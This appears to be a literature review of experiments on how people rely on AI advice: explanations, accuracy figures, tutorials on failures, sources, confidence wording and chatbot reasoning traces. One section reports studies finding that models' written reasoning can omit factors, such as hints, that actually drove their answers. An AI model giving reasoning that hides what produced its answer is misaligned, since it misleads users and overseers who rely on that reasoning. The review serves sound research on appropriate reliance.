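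Few of the systems in these older collections were chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, restrict their meta-analysis to generative AI. They used AI agents to find and select papers and extract the results, and checked samples of the agents' work themselves. By October 2026, the collection had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People did better with AI than alone, by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 results that also covered the AI working alone, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Almost none of the papers were in the earlier collection, so this is a largely independent replication of its main result.

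Unlike the 2024 analysis, *AutoAnalysis* found that AI improved people's performance more when it provided an explanation (p = .002). This doesn't contradict Haag's small estimate, because the improvement was measured against people working without AI, not against people who received the same help without an explanation. The AIs that provided explanations may also have been better or been tested on easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues examined many features like this without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as a hypothesis for future experiments. They report no similar link between explanations and synergy.

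Even this newer collection lags behind current AI, because it includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear. Today's best models are far more capable than most of the systems in the older experiments. If synergy is harder to achieve when the AI is better than the person, it may become rarer as models improve. But that prediction relies on comparisons between different tasks, and it may not hold when people and AI do different parts of the work. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations that divided the work did better on average, both compared with people alone and compared with whichever of the person or the AI was better alone.

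These meta-analyses recorded whether people saw an explanation, but none measured how well people understood the AI. Haag excluded experiments in which participants had to predict the AI's output, and could not examine the role of AI literacy because most studies did not report it. The small average benefit could therefore mean that explanations rarely improve understanding, or that better understanding rarely improves decisions.

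## Experiments that teach people how an AI works or where it fails

The experiments described so far mostly changed what people saw on the screen. Others teach people about a system before they use it. If researchers also test what people learned, they can see whether a lesson that improves understanding also improves decisions.

Some lessons cover how a system produces its output, others how often it is right, and others which cases it tends to get wrong.

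### How the system works

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) describes some encouraging early results. Kulesza and colleagues found that people given insight into how a music recommender worked formed more accurate mental models and were more satisfied with the recommendations. In research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, drivers who understood the system's logic were better able to override unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to operate it.

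These results may not carry over to systems whose mistakes are harder to notice or predict. People can tell whether they like a song without knowing why the software picked it, and drivers who learn how cruise control works probably also learn when it won't brake.

Rismani and colleagues tested a lesson about a writing assistant based on a language model. They asked 48 people who knew little about such assistants to write a cover letter for a customer service job in 15 to 20 minutes. When a writer pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. Writers could also steer the suggestions by typing instructions in a separate box. The researchers planted one grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions.

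Before writing, half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, which was meant to give them a functional mental model. The other half watched a nine-minute video meant to give them a structural mental model. It covered the same material, but also explained that a language model generates a list of suggestions, which the software then filters, and showed how the existing text and the instructions affect the results. Everyone then took a seven-question quiz.

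| | Taught how to use it | Also taught how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz score (out of 7) | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Knew that the software filters suggestions | 21% | 79% |
| Knew that text and instructions go to the same model | 25% | 67% |
| Suggestions accepted per request | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Share of the letter that the writer typed | 61% | 58% |
| Share of accepted suggestions with errors | 15% | 23% |
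| Suggestions with errors accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| "CoAuthor was easy to use" (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 4.4 |

People who watched the longer video knew more about the assistant, but their letters contained more errors, by 0.67 standard deviations, according to the grammar checker Grammarly. The two groups did not differ measurably in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in how many instructions they gave. The researchers rated the two groups' letters about equally for relevance, flow and tone.

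Rismani and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that learning how the assistant worked made it seem more competent, so people trusted it too much. However, they did not ask about trust in their questionnaire, and the answers don't suggest that people trusted the assistant without question. Both groups disagreed that its suggestions were free of errors, with average ratings of 1.7 and 2.1 out of 5. Both groups also avoided many of the suggestions with planted errors, which someone choosing at random would have picked about 40% of the time.

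Another possibility is that the lesson taught people nothing that could help them find the mistakes. To notice a misspelt word, a writer needs to know English, not how a language model works. The video may even have misled people, because "the software filters the suggestions" could sound like a quality check, but the software added the planted errors after filtering.

The interviews also suggest why knowing how the assistant worked made little difference to how people used it. Participants in both groups said they accepted suggestions that sounded like something they would write or fitted the sentence they had started. They felt in control because they could decide when to ask for a suggestion and whether to use it. Those who knew how the assistant worked tended to write slightly more detailed instructions.

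There are several reasons to doubt that the lesson did harm:

- The sample was small, and the number of errors in the letters was one of more than a dozen outcomes.
- The researchers used a one-sided test even though the effect ran against their prediction. A one-sided test of that prediction could not have detected more errors. A two-sided test of the same figures gives a p-value of about .025, so the result still passes the usual threshold, but not by much.
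- The group that learned how the assistant worked had fewer native English speakers (42% compared with 67%). After the researchers accounted for native language, the difference in accepted errors was no longer statistically significant (p = .073). They report no such adjustment for the errors in the finished letters.
- The video on how the assistant worked was five minutes longer, so people may have been more tired or less attentive afterwards. Only 79% of them correctly answered the quiz question on whether the assistant used AI, compared with everyone in the other group.
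- In a pilot with eight people, the difference ran the other way. Errors appeared in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked and 22% of those accepted by the others.

The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that this lesson did not help people catch mistakes, but only weak evidence that it made them worse at catching them. Similarly, in the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see how the model worked were often worse at correcting its large errors. In both cases, people had accurate information about how the system worked but still had to work out for themselves which outputs were wrong.

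### How often it is right

People often make little use of information about an AI's accuracy, even though it seems to be what they need to calibrate their trust. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) describes earlier experiments by Yin and colleagues in which people predicted whether someone would want a second date. Without an accuracy figure, people's final answers agreed with the AI's about 75% of the time. Agreement did not change when the researchers said the AI was 60% or 70% accurate, and it rose to only about 80% when they said it was 90% or 95% accurate.

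He and colleagues wondered whether people had trouble understanding such a percentage. They asked 281 people to decide on ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One group saw only the advice, and another also learned that the AI was 75% accurate. A third group got the same figure with a comparison. For example, some people read that the AI was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, while others read about the punctuality of French trains or the effectiveness of the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid.

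Neither the accuracy figure nor the comparisons measurably changed how much people relied on the AI. People were right 54% of the time with the advice alone, 55% when they also saw the accuracy figure, and 48% when they saw both the figure and a comparison. The AI was right on seven of the ten applications, so anyone who accepted all its advice would have scored 70%.

The researchers describe the problem as under-reliance, which may have arisen because people overestimated their own skill. But participants agreed with the AI on about 70% of the applications, almost exactly the share it got right. If they had chosen at random which 70% of its answers to accept, they would have scored 58% on average. They averaged 52%, so they did worse than chance at choosing which answers to accept. The researchers had deliberately included applications that were hard to judge, which may be why people's judgement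 was so misleading.

It isn't clear why the comparisons lowered accuracy. He et al. suggest that the comparisons reminded people that the AI could be wrong, so following its advice felt riskier than trusting their own judgement. But seeing a comparison did not measurably reduce how often people agreed with the AI, and trust scores were about the same with or without one.

In a second experiment, 248 people saw all three comparisons in turn. They knew much more about weather forecasts than about French trains, but relied on the AI about equally with either comparison. Everyone saw comparisons, so the experiment could not show whether people would have done better without them. The researchers also did not objectively test whether the comparisons improved understanding. In the first experiment, some people said the percentage had been clear enough on its own.

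Telling people the AI's accuracy had more effect in *Beyond Predictions* (2025), by Behzad, Gurney and colleagues. Participants decided whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. Some saw only the AI's advice, while others were also told that the AI was right 80% of the time. Those told the accuracy figure had 31% higher odds of following the advice. The estimated increase was about the same for right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that the figure helped people distinguish between them. People told the figure scored 79.6% on average, compared with 79.0% for those who saw only the advice.

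People also need to know their own accuracy to make good use of an AI's accuracy figure. In a pilot for the loan experiment, people working alone were right only 43% of the time. Someone who mistakenly expected to get 80% right might choose not to follow an AI that is 75% accurate, even though following it would improve their accuracy.

### Learning about one's own limits

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tried to correct people's view of their own ability. They gave 249 people two sets of six logical reasoning questions, each with four possible answers. People answered alone, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on four questions in each set. After each set, people estimated how many they had answered correctly.

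Between the sets, everyone answered four more questions. Half the participants then learned the correct answers and, when they had made a mistake, read why their choice was wrong. The AI gave misleading advice on two of these four questions, so this tutorial also showed people that the AI could fail.

In the first set, people who overestimated their score had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who estimated their score correctly. They were also right less often, at 45% compared with 61%. Overconfidence may have made them ignore good advice, but a low score also makes an overestimate more likely, so some people may have ended up in the overconfident group because they did badly.

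After the tutorial, the average score of people who had overestimated themselves rose from 46% to 51%, though not by a statistically significant amount. The average score of people who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. He et al. conclude that the tutorial helped the first group rely on the AI more appropriately and may have hurt the second group.

Much of this pattern could have appeared without any tutorial, through regression to the mean. Luck matters in a set of only six questions, and people who were lucky are more likely to have underestimated their score. On the next set, their luck will usually be closer to average and their scores will fall. The reverse is true of people who were unlucky. Both groups did move towards the overall average of 57%.

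To rule this out, the researchers would have to compare people who took the tutorial with people who had misjudged their scores in the same way but did not take it. Their main tests instead compare the same people before and after the tutorial. When they compared the second-set results of everyone who took the tutorial with those of everyone who did not, they found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

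The same problem affects the evidence that the tutorial improved self-assessment. Among people who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.7 questions to 1.1. This analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, so some improvement was likely even if the tutorial did nothing. The experiment therefore does not establish that the tutorial improved self-assessment, and it leaves open whether better self-assessment helps people use AI.

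### Where the system fails

In principle, knowing where an AI fails is more useful than knowing how often it fails, because people can focus their checking on the answers most likely to be wrong. In the earlier made-up example, the AI was right 95% of the time, and the user caught 60% of the errors they checked but overturned 5% of the right answers. Checking every answer lowered accuracy from 95% to 93.25%.

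Now suppose that 10 of every 100 cases are of a difficult type and contain three of the AI's five errors. A user who knows this can check only those 10 answers instead of all 100 and accept the rest. Even if they are no better at checking than before, they can expect to correct 1.8 errors and spoil 0.35 right answers, which raises accuracy to 96.45%.

Teaching people where an AI fails works only if its errors follow a pattern they can learn. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this with systems whose error patterns were easier or harder to learn. According to Rismani and colleagues, such research has shown that more accurate mental models can support better decisions.

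Chiang and Yin taught people about a common weakness of machine learning models, which may perform worse on data unlike their training data. According to He and colleagues, this brief lesson reduced over-reliance on unfamiliar data. People can learn from the lesson when to be suspicious, which they can't learn from a general warning that AI makes mistakes. In other work, Chiang and Yin concluded that tutorials in a suitable form can help some people rely on models more appropriately.

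*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a less specific lesson, which did not help. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that highlighted the words behind each prediction. They judged ten reviews before the lesson and ten after it, and the AI was right about eight in each set.

In between, 177 of them practised finding the AI's mistakes on eight reviews. They corrected the highlighted words, said whether the advice was right and then received feedback. The researchers balanced these reviews so that the advice was right on half of them and the highlights were informative on half. The other 57 judged eight reviews in the usual way, without feedback.

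| People who practised finding mistakes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 67% | 63% |
| Agreement with the AI | 68% | 66% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The practice did not improve people's estimates of the AI's accuracy or help them rely on it more appropriately. Their own accuracy fell significantly. The practice did not necessarily cause this drop, because sessions averaged about 51 minutes and people may have become tired. Changes in reliance did not differ measurably between the groups, including the group that had no practice.

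He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early led people to underestimate it. Reliance fell most in the group that began with the AI's mistakes, although the order of the reviews made no statistically significant difference. But participants already underestimated the AI. Across all groups, they estimated that it had been right on about 5.8 of the first ten reviews and 5.8 of the last ten, when it had been right on eight each time. Practising on reviews where it was wrong half the time was unlikely to correct this.

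People may also have learned from the practice that the AI makes mistakes, but not where it makes them. The researchers had paired both right and wrong advice with both clear and unclear highlights, so people could not use the clarity of the highlights to tell whether the advice was right. They may have become more sceptical in general, which is unhelpful when an AI is much more accurate than the people using it.

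Explaining why a system fails can also lead people to trust it too much. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that people came to distrust an automated aid after seeing it make mistakes. Knowing why the aid might err made them trust it and rely on it more, even when this was unwarranted. One possible reason is that people treat a mistake with a known cause as an exception, even though they still can't tell when it will happen again.

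### Showing the risk of error for each answer

A designer can show the risk of error next to each answer, so that people don't have to remember where an AI fails. In their income experiment, Behzad and colleagues did this by training a second model to predict when the AI would be wrong. The second model grouped similar people together, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right about people in that group. For example, if the AI predicted a low income for someone, the participant might also read that its accuracy for similar individuals was 82.5%.

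The 272 participants each made 40 decisions. They earned more for correct answers and learned after each decision whether they had been right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40. One group worked without the AI, and the other four saw its advice in different forms.

| Help on the screen | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Advice only | 79.0% |
| Advice and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Advice and confidence in each answer | 82.5% |
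| Advice, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

People who saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy for similar people did significantly better than people without AI. Their average scores were slightly above the AI's 80%, though the researchers did not test that difference. Showing the AI's accuracy for similar people helped no more than showing an ordinary confidence score. People who saw it scored 2.5 percentage points higher than people who saw only the AI's advice, a difference small enough to be due to chance in groups of about 55 people.

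The clearest effect was on which answers people followed. The researchers chose the AI's eight wrong answers so that the figures shown were low enough to be a useful warning for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four. When the figures were low, people's odds of following the wrong answer were 39% lower with confidence scores, and 45% lower with accuracy for similar people, than with the advice alone.

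But when the figures were misleadingly high, the odds of following a wrong answer were 2.8 times as high with confidence scores and 1.9 times as high with accuracy for similar people. Participants used the information, so its value depended on how well it identified the AI's errors. The second model was only moderately good at this, correctly classifying the first model's answers as right or wrong 66% of the time.

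Behzad and colleagues conclude that telling people about the AI's strengths and weaknesses helped them calibrate their trust slightly better than showing them confidence scores did. The differences between the two groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish this.

It also provides little evidence that participants understood the AI better. The groups did not differ in how well they felt they understood it, and the researchers did not test whether participants could predict its errors without the figures. The researchers also did not show participants why certain people were hard to classify, because they feared that the second model's reasoning would overwhelm participants. Users can follow a warning that an answer is risky without learning anything about the system that would help them once the warning is gone.

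### Whether knowledge of failures helps more

It seems plausible that teaching people where an AI fails would help them more than teaching them how it works, but the evidence is weak. None of these experiments taught some people how a system worked and others where it failed, then compared their decisions on the same task. The best support comes from Chiang and Yin's lesson on unfamiliar data and from the warnings in the income experiment. Rismani and colleagues' result also fits, since participants learned about how the AI worked but did not catch more mistakes. But these studies differ in so many ways that something other than the subject of the lesson may explain their results.

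The debugging experiment is evidence against the broad claim that any experience of an AI's failures is useful. It is weaker evidence on whether teaching people a reliable pattern of errors helps, because its participants had no clear pattern to learn.

Knowing how a system works may also help when people can use that knowledge to predict where it will fail, as drivers probably can with cruise control. Someone who knows that a model was trained only on city apartments might reasonably distrust its price estimate for a farmhouse. Participants in the writing experiment could not make a similar inference, because they had learned nothing about the assistant that would help them predict which suggestions would contain errors.

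A direct test would randomly assign people to lessons of equal length on how a system works, where it fails, both, or something unrelated. Researchers would ask participants to predict the system's errors on new cases before using it, then measure how often they followed its right and wrong advice. If the lesson on failures improved participants' predictions but not their decisions, lack of understanding would not be the main obstacle to better decisions. If the lesson on how the system works improved both, participants could have worked out the failures for themselves.

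## Experiments with chatbots and their written reasoning

A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, so its errors are harder to summarize in a lesson than those of a system that does one job. Its explanations also differ, because the language model behind it writes both the answer and the reasons, in the same fluent prose. When the answer is wrong, the reasons usually support it anyway, and they may not describe how the model arrived at it. Many people also ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, so they have little to check it against.

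### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

In the hotel-review experiments, software calculated which words had influenced the classifier, whereas a reasoning trace is just more text from the model. Researchers call a trace faithful if its steps determine the answer. A model might instead pick an answer because of a hint in the question, then write out a derivation that doesn't mention the hint.

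*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) describes the evidence on the faithfulness of written reasoning as mixed. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models can leave out factors that demonstrably drove their answers, and a 2025 study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, found the same. But written reasoning may be more faithful when a model cannot do the task without it. The 2026 paper tested this on tasks in which every step has one right result, by replacing a step in a model's reasoning with a wrong one and letting the model continue. Capable models did no better than chance without written steps, and larger models followed the wrong step more.

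In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), models depended on their written reasoning less often for questions in English than for questions in languages with less training text, probably because they could recall more answers in English. Written reasoning can therefore show how a model reached one answer but not how it reached another, and readers can't easily tell when it does.

Fok and Weld's argument about verification implies that an unfaithful trace can still be useful if the user can check its steps. The trace becomes a problem when users treat it as proof that the model worked carefully.

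A trace may also contain clues to an error that are unrelated to the content of its steps. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) compared successful and failed attempts at logic problems of similar difficulty. In failed attempts, models often began checking earlier, repeated similar operations more and settled on an answer sooner. Software could use these patterns to identify many wrong answers before the model gave them. Ordinary readers would struggle to do the same because they see a single trace, without a successful one for comparison.

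### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of explanations and sources. The researchers gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a supposed chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. To make the explanations comparable, the researchers asked ChatGPT to justify both the right and the wrong answers.

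| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers followed | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence when the AI was right (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

People who saw only the answer followed wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot answered correctly, and the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

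Explanations led people to follow more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, while sources led them to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The figures imply that people were right about 45% of the time with the answer alone, 48% with an explanation, 53% with sources and 52% with both. These percentages depend on the tricky questions and on an AI that was wrong half the time, so they are weak evidence of how often people are right when they use a chatbot in daily life.

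In an earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si and colleagues (2024) studied fact-checking with only 16 people per condition. According to Kim and colleagues, Si's team also found that explanations made people rely more on the AI even when it was wrong, and that contradictions within the explanations could reduce this reliance.

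In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, 83% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. So a contradiction roughly cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect, but most people still accepted the answer. The researchers didn't assign contradictions at random, so the three questions may just have been easier.

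The benefit of sources is better established because the researchers controlled who saw them and when. It's less clear how the sources helped, since 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them and 20% for people who had none. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with.

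The links in this experiment were also unusually good, since they all led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation that found AI search engines frequently gave inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly. A citation helps a user catch an error if the user opens it and the page is relevant, but an unopened citation may only make the answer look well researched.

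Making the evidence easier to inspect doesn't guarantee that people will use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked the claims in a chatbot's answers about research papers to supporting evidence. The 26 participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on it didn't change measurably. Some had little time to edit the answers, and a study this small could easily miss a moderate change in behaviour.

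How people work with a chatbot's text probably matters as well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 77 people used a chatbot set up to give plausible misinformation. The people who over-relied least made sure they understood the task and went through the material in detail. Those who over-relied most tended to skip that first step and copy whole paragraphs. These habits involve understanding the work rather than the AI.

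### Solving problems with the model's reasoning on screen

Companies often present visible reasoning as a form of transparency. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing a chatbot's reasoning helps people solve problems. The 559 participants answered ten logic questions in the style of the American law school admission test, using a chatbot that was right on five. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. Another saw a summary of its reasoning together with the answer. The third saw the full reasoning first and had to press a button to see the answer.

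| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, then button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Questions answered correctly (out of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting and exciting the system was (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

The comparison between the first two groups is the most informative because both used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust and made the system more appealing, but they didn't help people solve more problems. People may still have relied on the AI more, since the benefit of following more of its right answers could have been offset by following more of its wrong ones.

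The full-trace group scored about 0.7 questions lower than both other groups. This group used a different model because GPT-5 shows only summaries of its reasoning. The researchers chose questions on which the two models scored the same, but the models may still have differed in how clearly they wrote or how persuasive their mistakes were.

The button is a second difference. Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped people by giving them a chance to think before seeing the answer. It may have, but people could also skip the button and guess the AI's conclusion from a long, confusing trace. This combination of model, trace and button went with worse results, but the experiment can't show that a full trace would harm people if everything else stayed the same. As a better test, the researchers suggest showing one model's traces in full to some people and as summaries to others.

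No group judged its own performance well. People overestimated their scores by about two questions, and their estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores (correlations of 0.07 to 0.10). In their comments, 35% of the full-trace group and 28% of the summary group described using the AI as their main source of answers, while 21% and 29%, respectively, described working out their own answer first and comparing it with the AI's. Some people found the full traces too long, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

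The cost-benefit theory of Vasconcelos and colleagues predicts that an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes errors easier to spot. Fernandes and colleagues take the theory to predict that effortful explanations reduce over-reliance, and they see their results as evidence against it. But a long trace may take more effort to check than the problem itself, and in that case the theory would not predict a benefit.

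### A smaller study with a partly opposite result

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found some benefit from full traces. They showed high school graduates eight hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, four of which the AI had answered correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. All five groups of 25 people saw answers from the same model, DeepSeek R1.

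| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary of trace | Reasons for the answer | Reasons for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 46.9% |

People who saw full traces accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as people who saw reasons for and against, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. The table doesn't support the abstract's claims that traces increased acceptance of answers "regardless of their correctness" and that only two-sided explanations helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

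It doesn't establish the opposite either. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54% to 47% with two-sided explanations could easily be due to chance. The gain from full traces on right answers is larger but still uncertain, because each group had only 25 people.

When participants felt that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they felt that it hadn't helped. But they judged the answer correctly only 56% of the time when they felt that the trace had helped, compared with 67% when they felt that it hadn't. This suggests that participants treated a clear trace as a reason to accept the answer, although it was a poor one, and that a muddled trace may have been a useful warning.

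People also rated one-sided reasons as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for full traces. They rated the one-sided reasons higher even though a different model had written them afterwards, so they couldn't have been a record of how DeepSeek R1 reached its answer.

### When people know something the AI doesn't

A larger experiment shows that visible reasoning can influence people even when they know a limitation of the AI. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people predicted whether job candidates would be hired. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which had the largest effect on the outcome. The researchers told participants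 that the AI did not have this rating.

Participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, another read a short version of its reasoning and a third read a longer one.

| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
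| Agreement with the AI, extra rating for people | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups relied on the AI less once they had the extra rating, as they should have. But people who could read the AI's reasoning reduced their reliance less and benefited less from information the AI lacked. The length of the reasoning made no measurable difference. Making an initial decision first didn't remove the effect, which fits the earlier evidence that this is a weak safeguard.

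The loss is smaller than the paper's title might suggest. Reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first phase, when following the AI was a good policy, so the smaller gain is partly due to a higher starting point. The experiment is still useful because it separates knowing about a limitation from acting on it. The researchers told participants where the AI was weak, but its reasoning still made them more likely to follow its recommendations.

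### Finding mistakes in a trace

Checking a trace for errors is a different task from using it to solve a problem. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people reasoning in six formats and asked them to find planted mistakes. People found 95.5% of the mistakes in plain step-by-step reasoning, compared with 60% when the model gave a direct answer and 57.1% when it first set out a plan. Yet slightly more people preferred the format with a plan (26%) than plain step-by-step reasoning (22%).

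The two most popular structured formats also led to more false alarms. People reported errors in about 20% of correct reasoning traces with these formats, compared with 8% for plain steps. Each person judged each format only once in this task, so these rates probably reflect about five mistaken reports compared with two. The advantage in locating mistakes is larger, but it also comes from few judgements. Participants knew they were looking for errors, whereas ordinary users usually aren't looking for them.

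Interactive displays may help further. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Nguyen, 2025), people detected 73.5% of errors in ordinary written reasoning about maths problems and 85.6% with an interactive graph of the steps. *ReTrace* (2025) also turned traces into diagrams, which helped people understand how the reasoning was organised. But they judged the answers correctly 89% to 94% of the time with diagrams and 94% with the raw text. The questions were too easy to leave much room for improvement, so the study can't show whether understanding a trace better leads to better judgements.

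In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that people were less likely to notice a missing step in a model's reasoning than a contradiction or an invented detail. They showed each of 800 people one picture and scenario, with a model's moral judgement and the reasoning behind it. People reported an error in 69% of cases when the reasoning contradicted itself, 66% when it included invented details, and 39% when it left out an important step. When the reasoning was sound, 16% still reported an error. Readers can only spot an omission by thinking of something that isn't on the screen. Omissions were also the most common flaw in the real model outputs the researchers examined.

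An answer can be right even if a step in the written reasoning is wrong. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that models didn't use most of the errors in their traces to derive the final answer, often because they abandoned the path that contained them. A reader who rejects an answer at the first mistake may therefore reject many right answers.

### Confident wording and expressed doubt

A chatbot can also say how sure it is. This helps users decide which answers to check more carefully if the confidence it expresses matches its accuracy, but can mislead them if its tone is just a matter of style. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) examined the gap between a model's confidence and people's confidence in its answers. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of the study, people overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they read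 the model's usual explanations.

Park and colleagues tested tone by changing the wording of the reasoning but not its content. One version used hedged language, such as "might" and "perhaps", and another used confident language, such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". People reported an error in 50% of cases with hedged wording, 47% with the original wording and 41% with confident wording. Their trust in the model hardly changed.

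These rates seem to include sound reasoning, because they are too low to be averages for flawed reasoning alone. Reporting an error in sound reasoning is a false alarm, so part of the effect may be that confident wording made people less likely to object to anything. The researchers report that the effect was greatest for omissions, which suggests that confident wording also hid some real flaws, a problem that measuring trust alone would not have revealed.

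People in the experiment couldn't use the hedges to decide which answers to reject, because the researchers assigned the wording at random and "perhaps" was no more likely to accompany a mistake than a sound argument. Kim and colleagues report that earlier studies found some ways of showing uncertainty useful and others not.

Visible thinking can also change how people feel about a chatbot when correctness matters little. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed habits and feelings with a chatbot that displayed emotionally supportive thoughts, thoughts that emphasised expertise, or no thoughts. The displays changed how empathetic and trustworthy the chatbot seemed. The displayed thoughts were part of how the chatbot presented itself and gave people no way to check its advice.

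### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

Most experiments make participants choose an answer, but people in ordinary life can also say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this choice, with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

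The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong. People could ask for the AI's answer in the first four experiments, while in the last it appeared automatically. Some people in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

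| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
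| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI, people almost stopped saying "I don't know" and gave fewer right answers. The AI's answers must therefore have replaced some right answers as well as some "I don't know" responses. In the second experiment, the only one that measured confidence, average confidence rose with AI from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake, and from 38 to 74 when money was at stake.

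Incentives helped people resist the wrong advice but didn't remove its effect. In the third experiment, the figures imply that people lost an average of about half a cent per question without AI and six cents with it. People asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't.

Because the researchers made the advice wrong on purpose, these results don't show how much harm chatbots do in everyday use. The same shift from "I don't know" to the AI's answer would help people if the AI were usually right. Newer models often answered most of these film questions correctly, but all three that the researchers tried failed on the hardest one.

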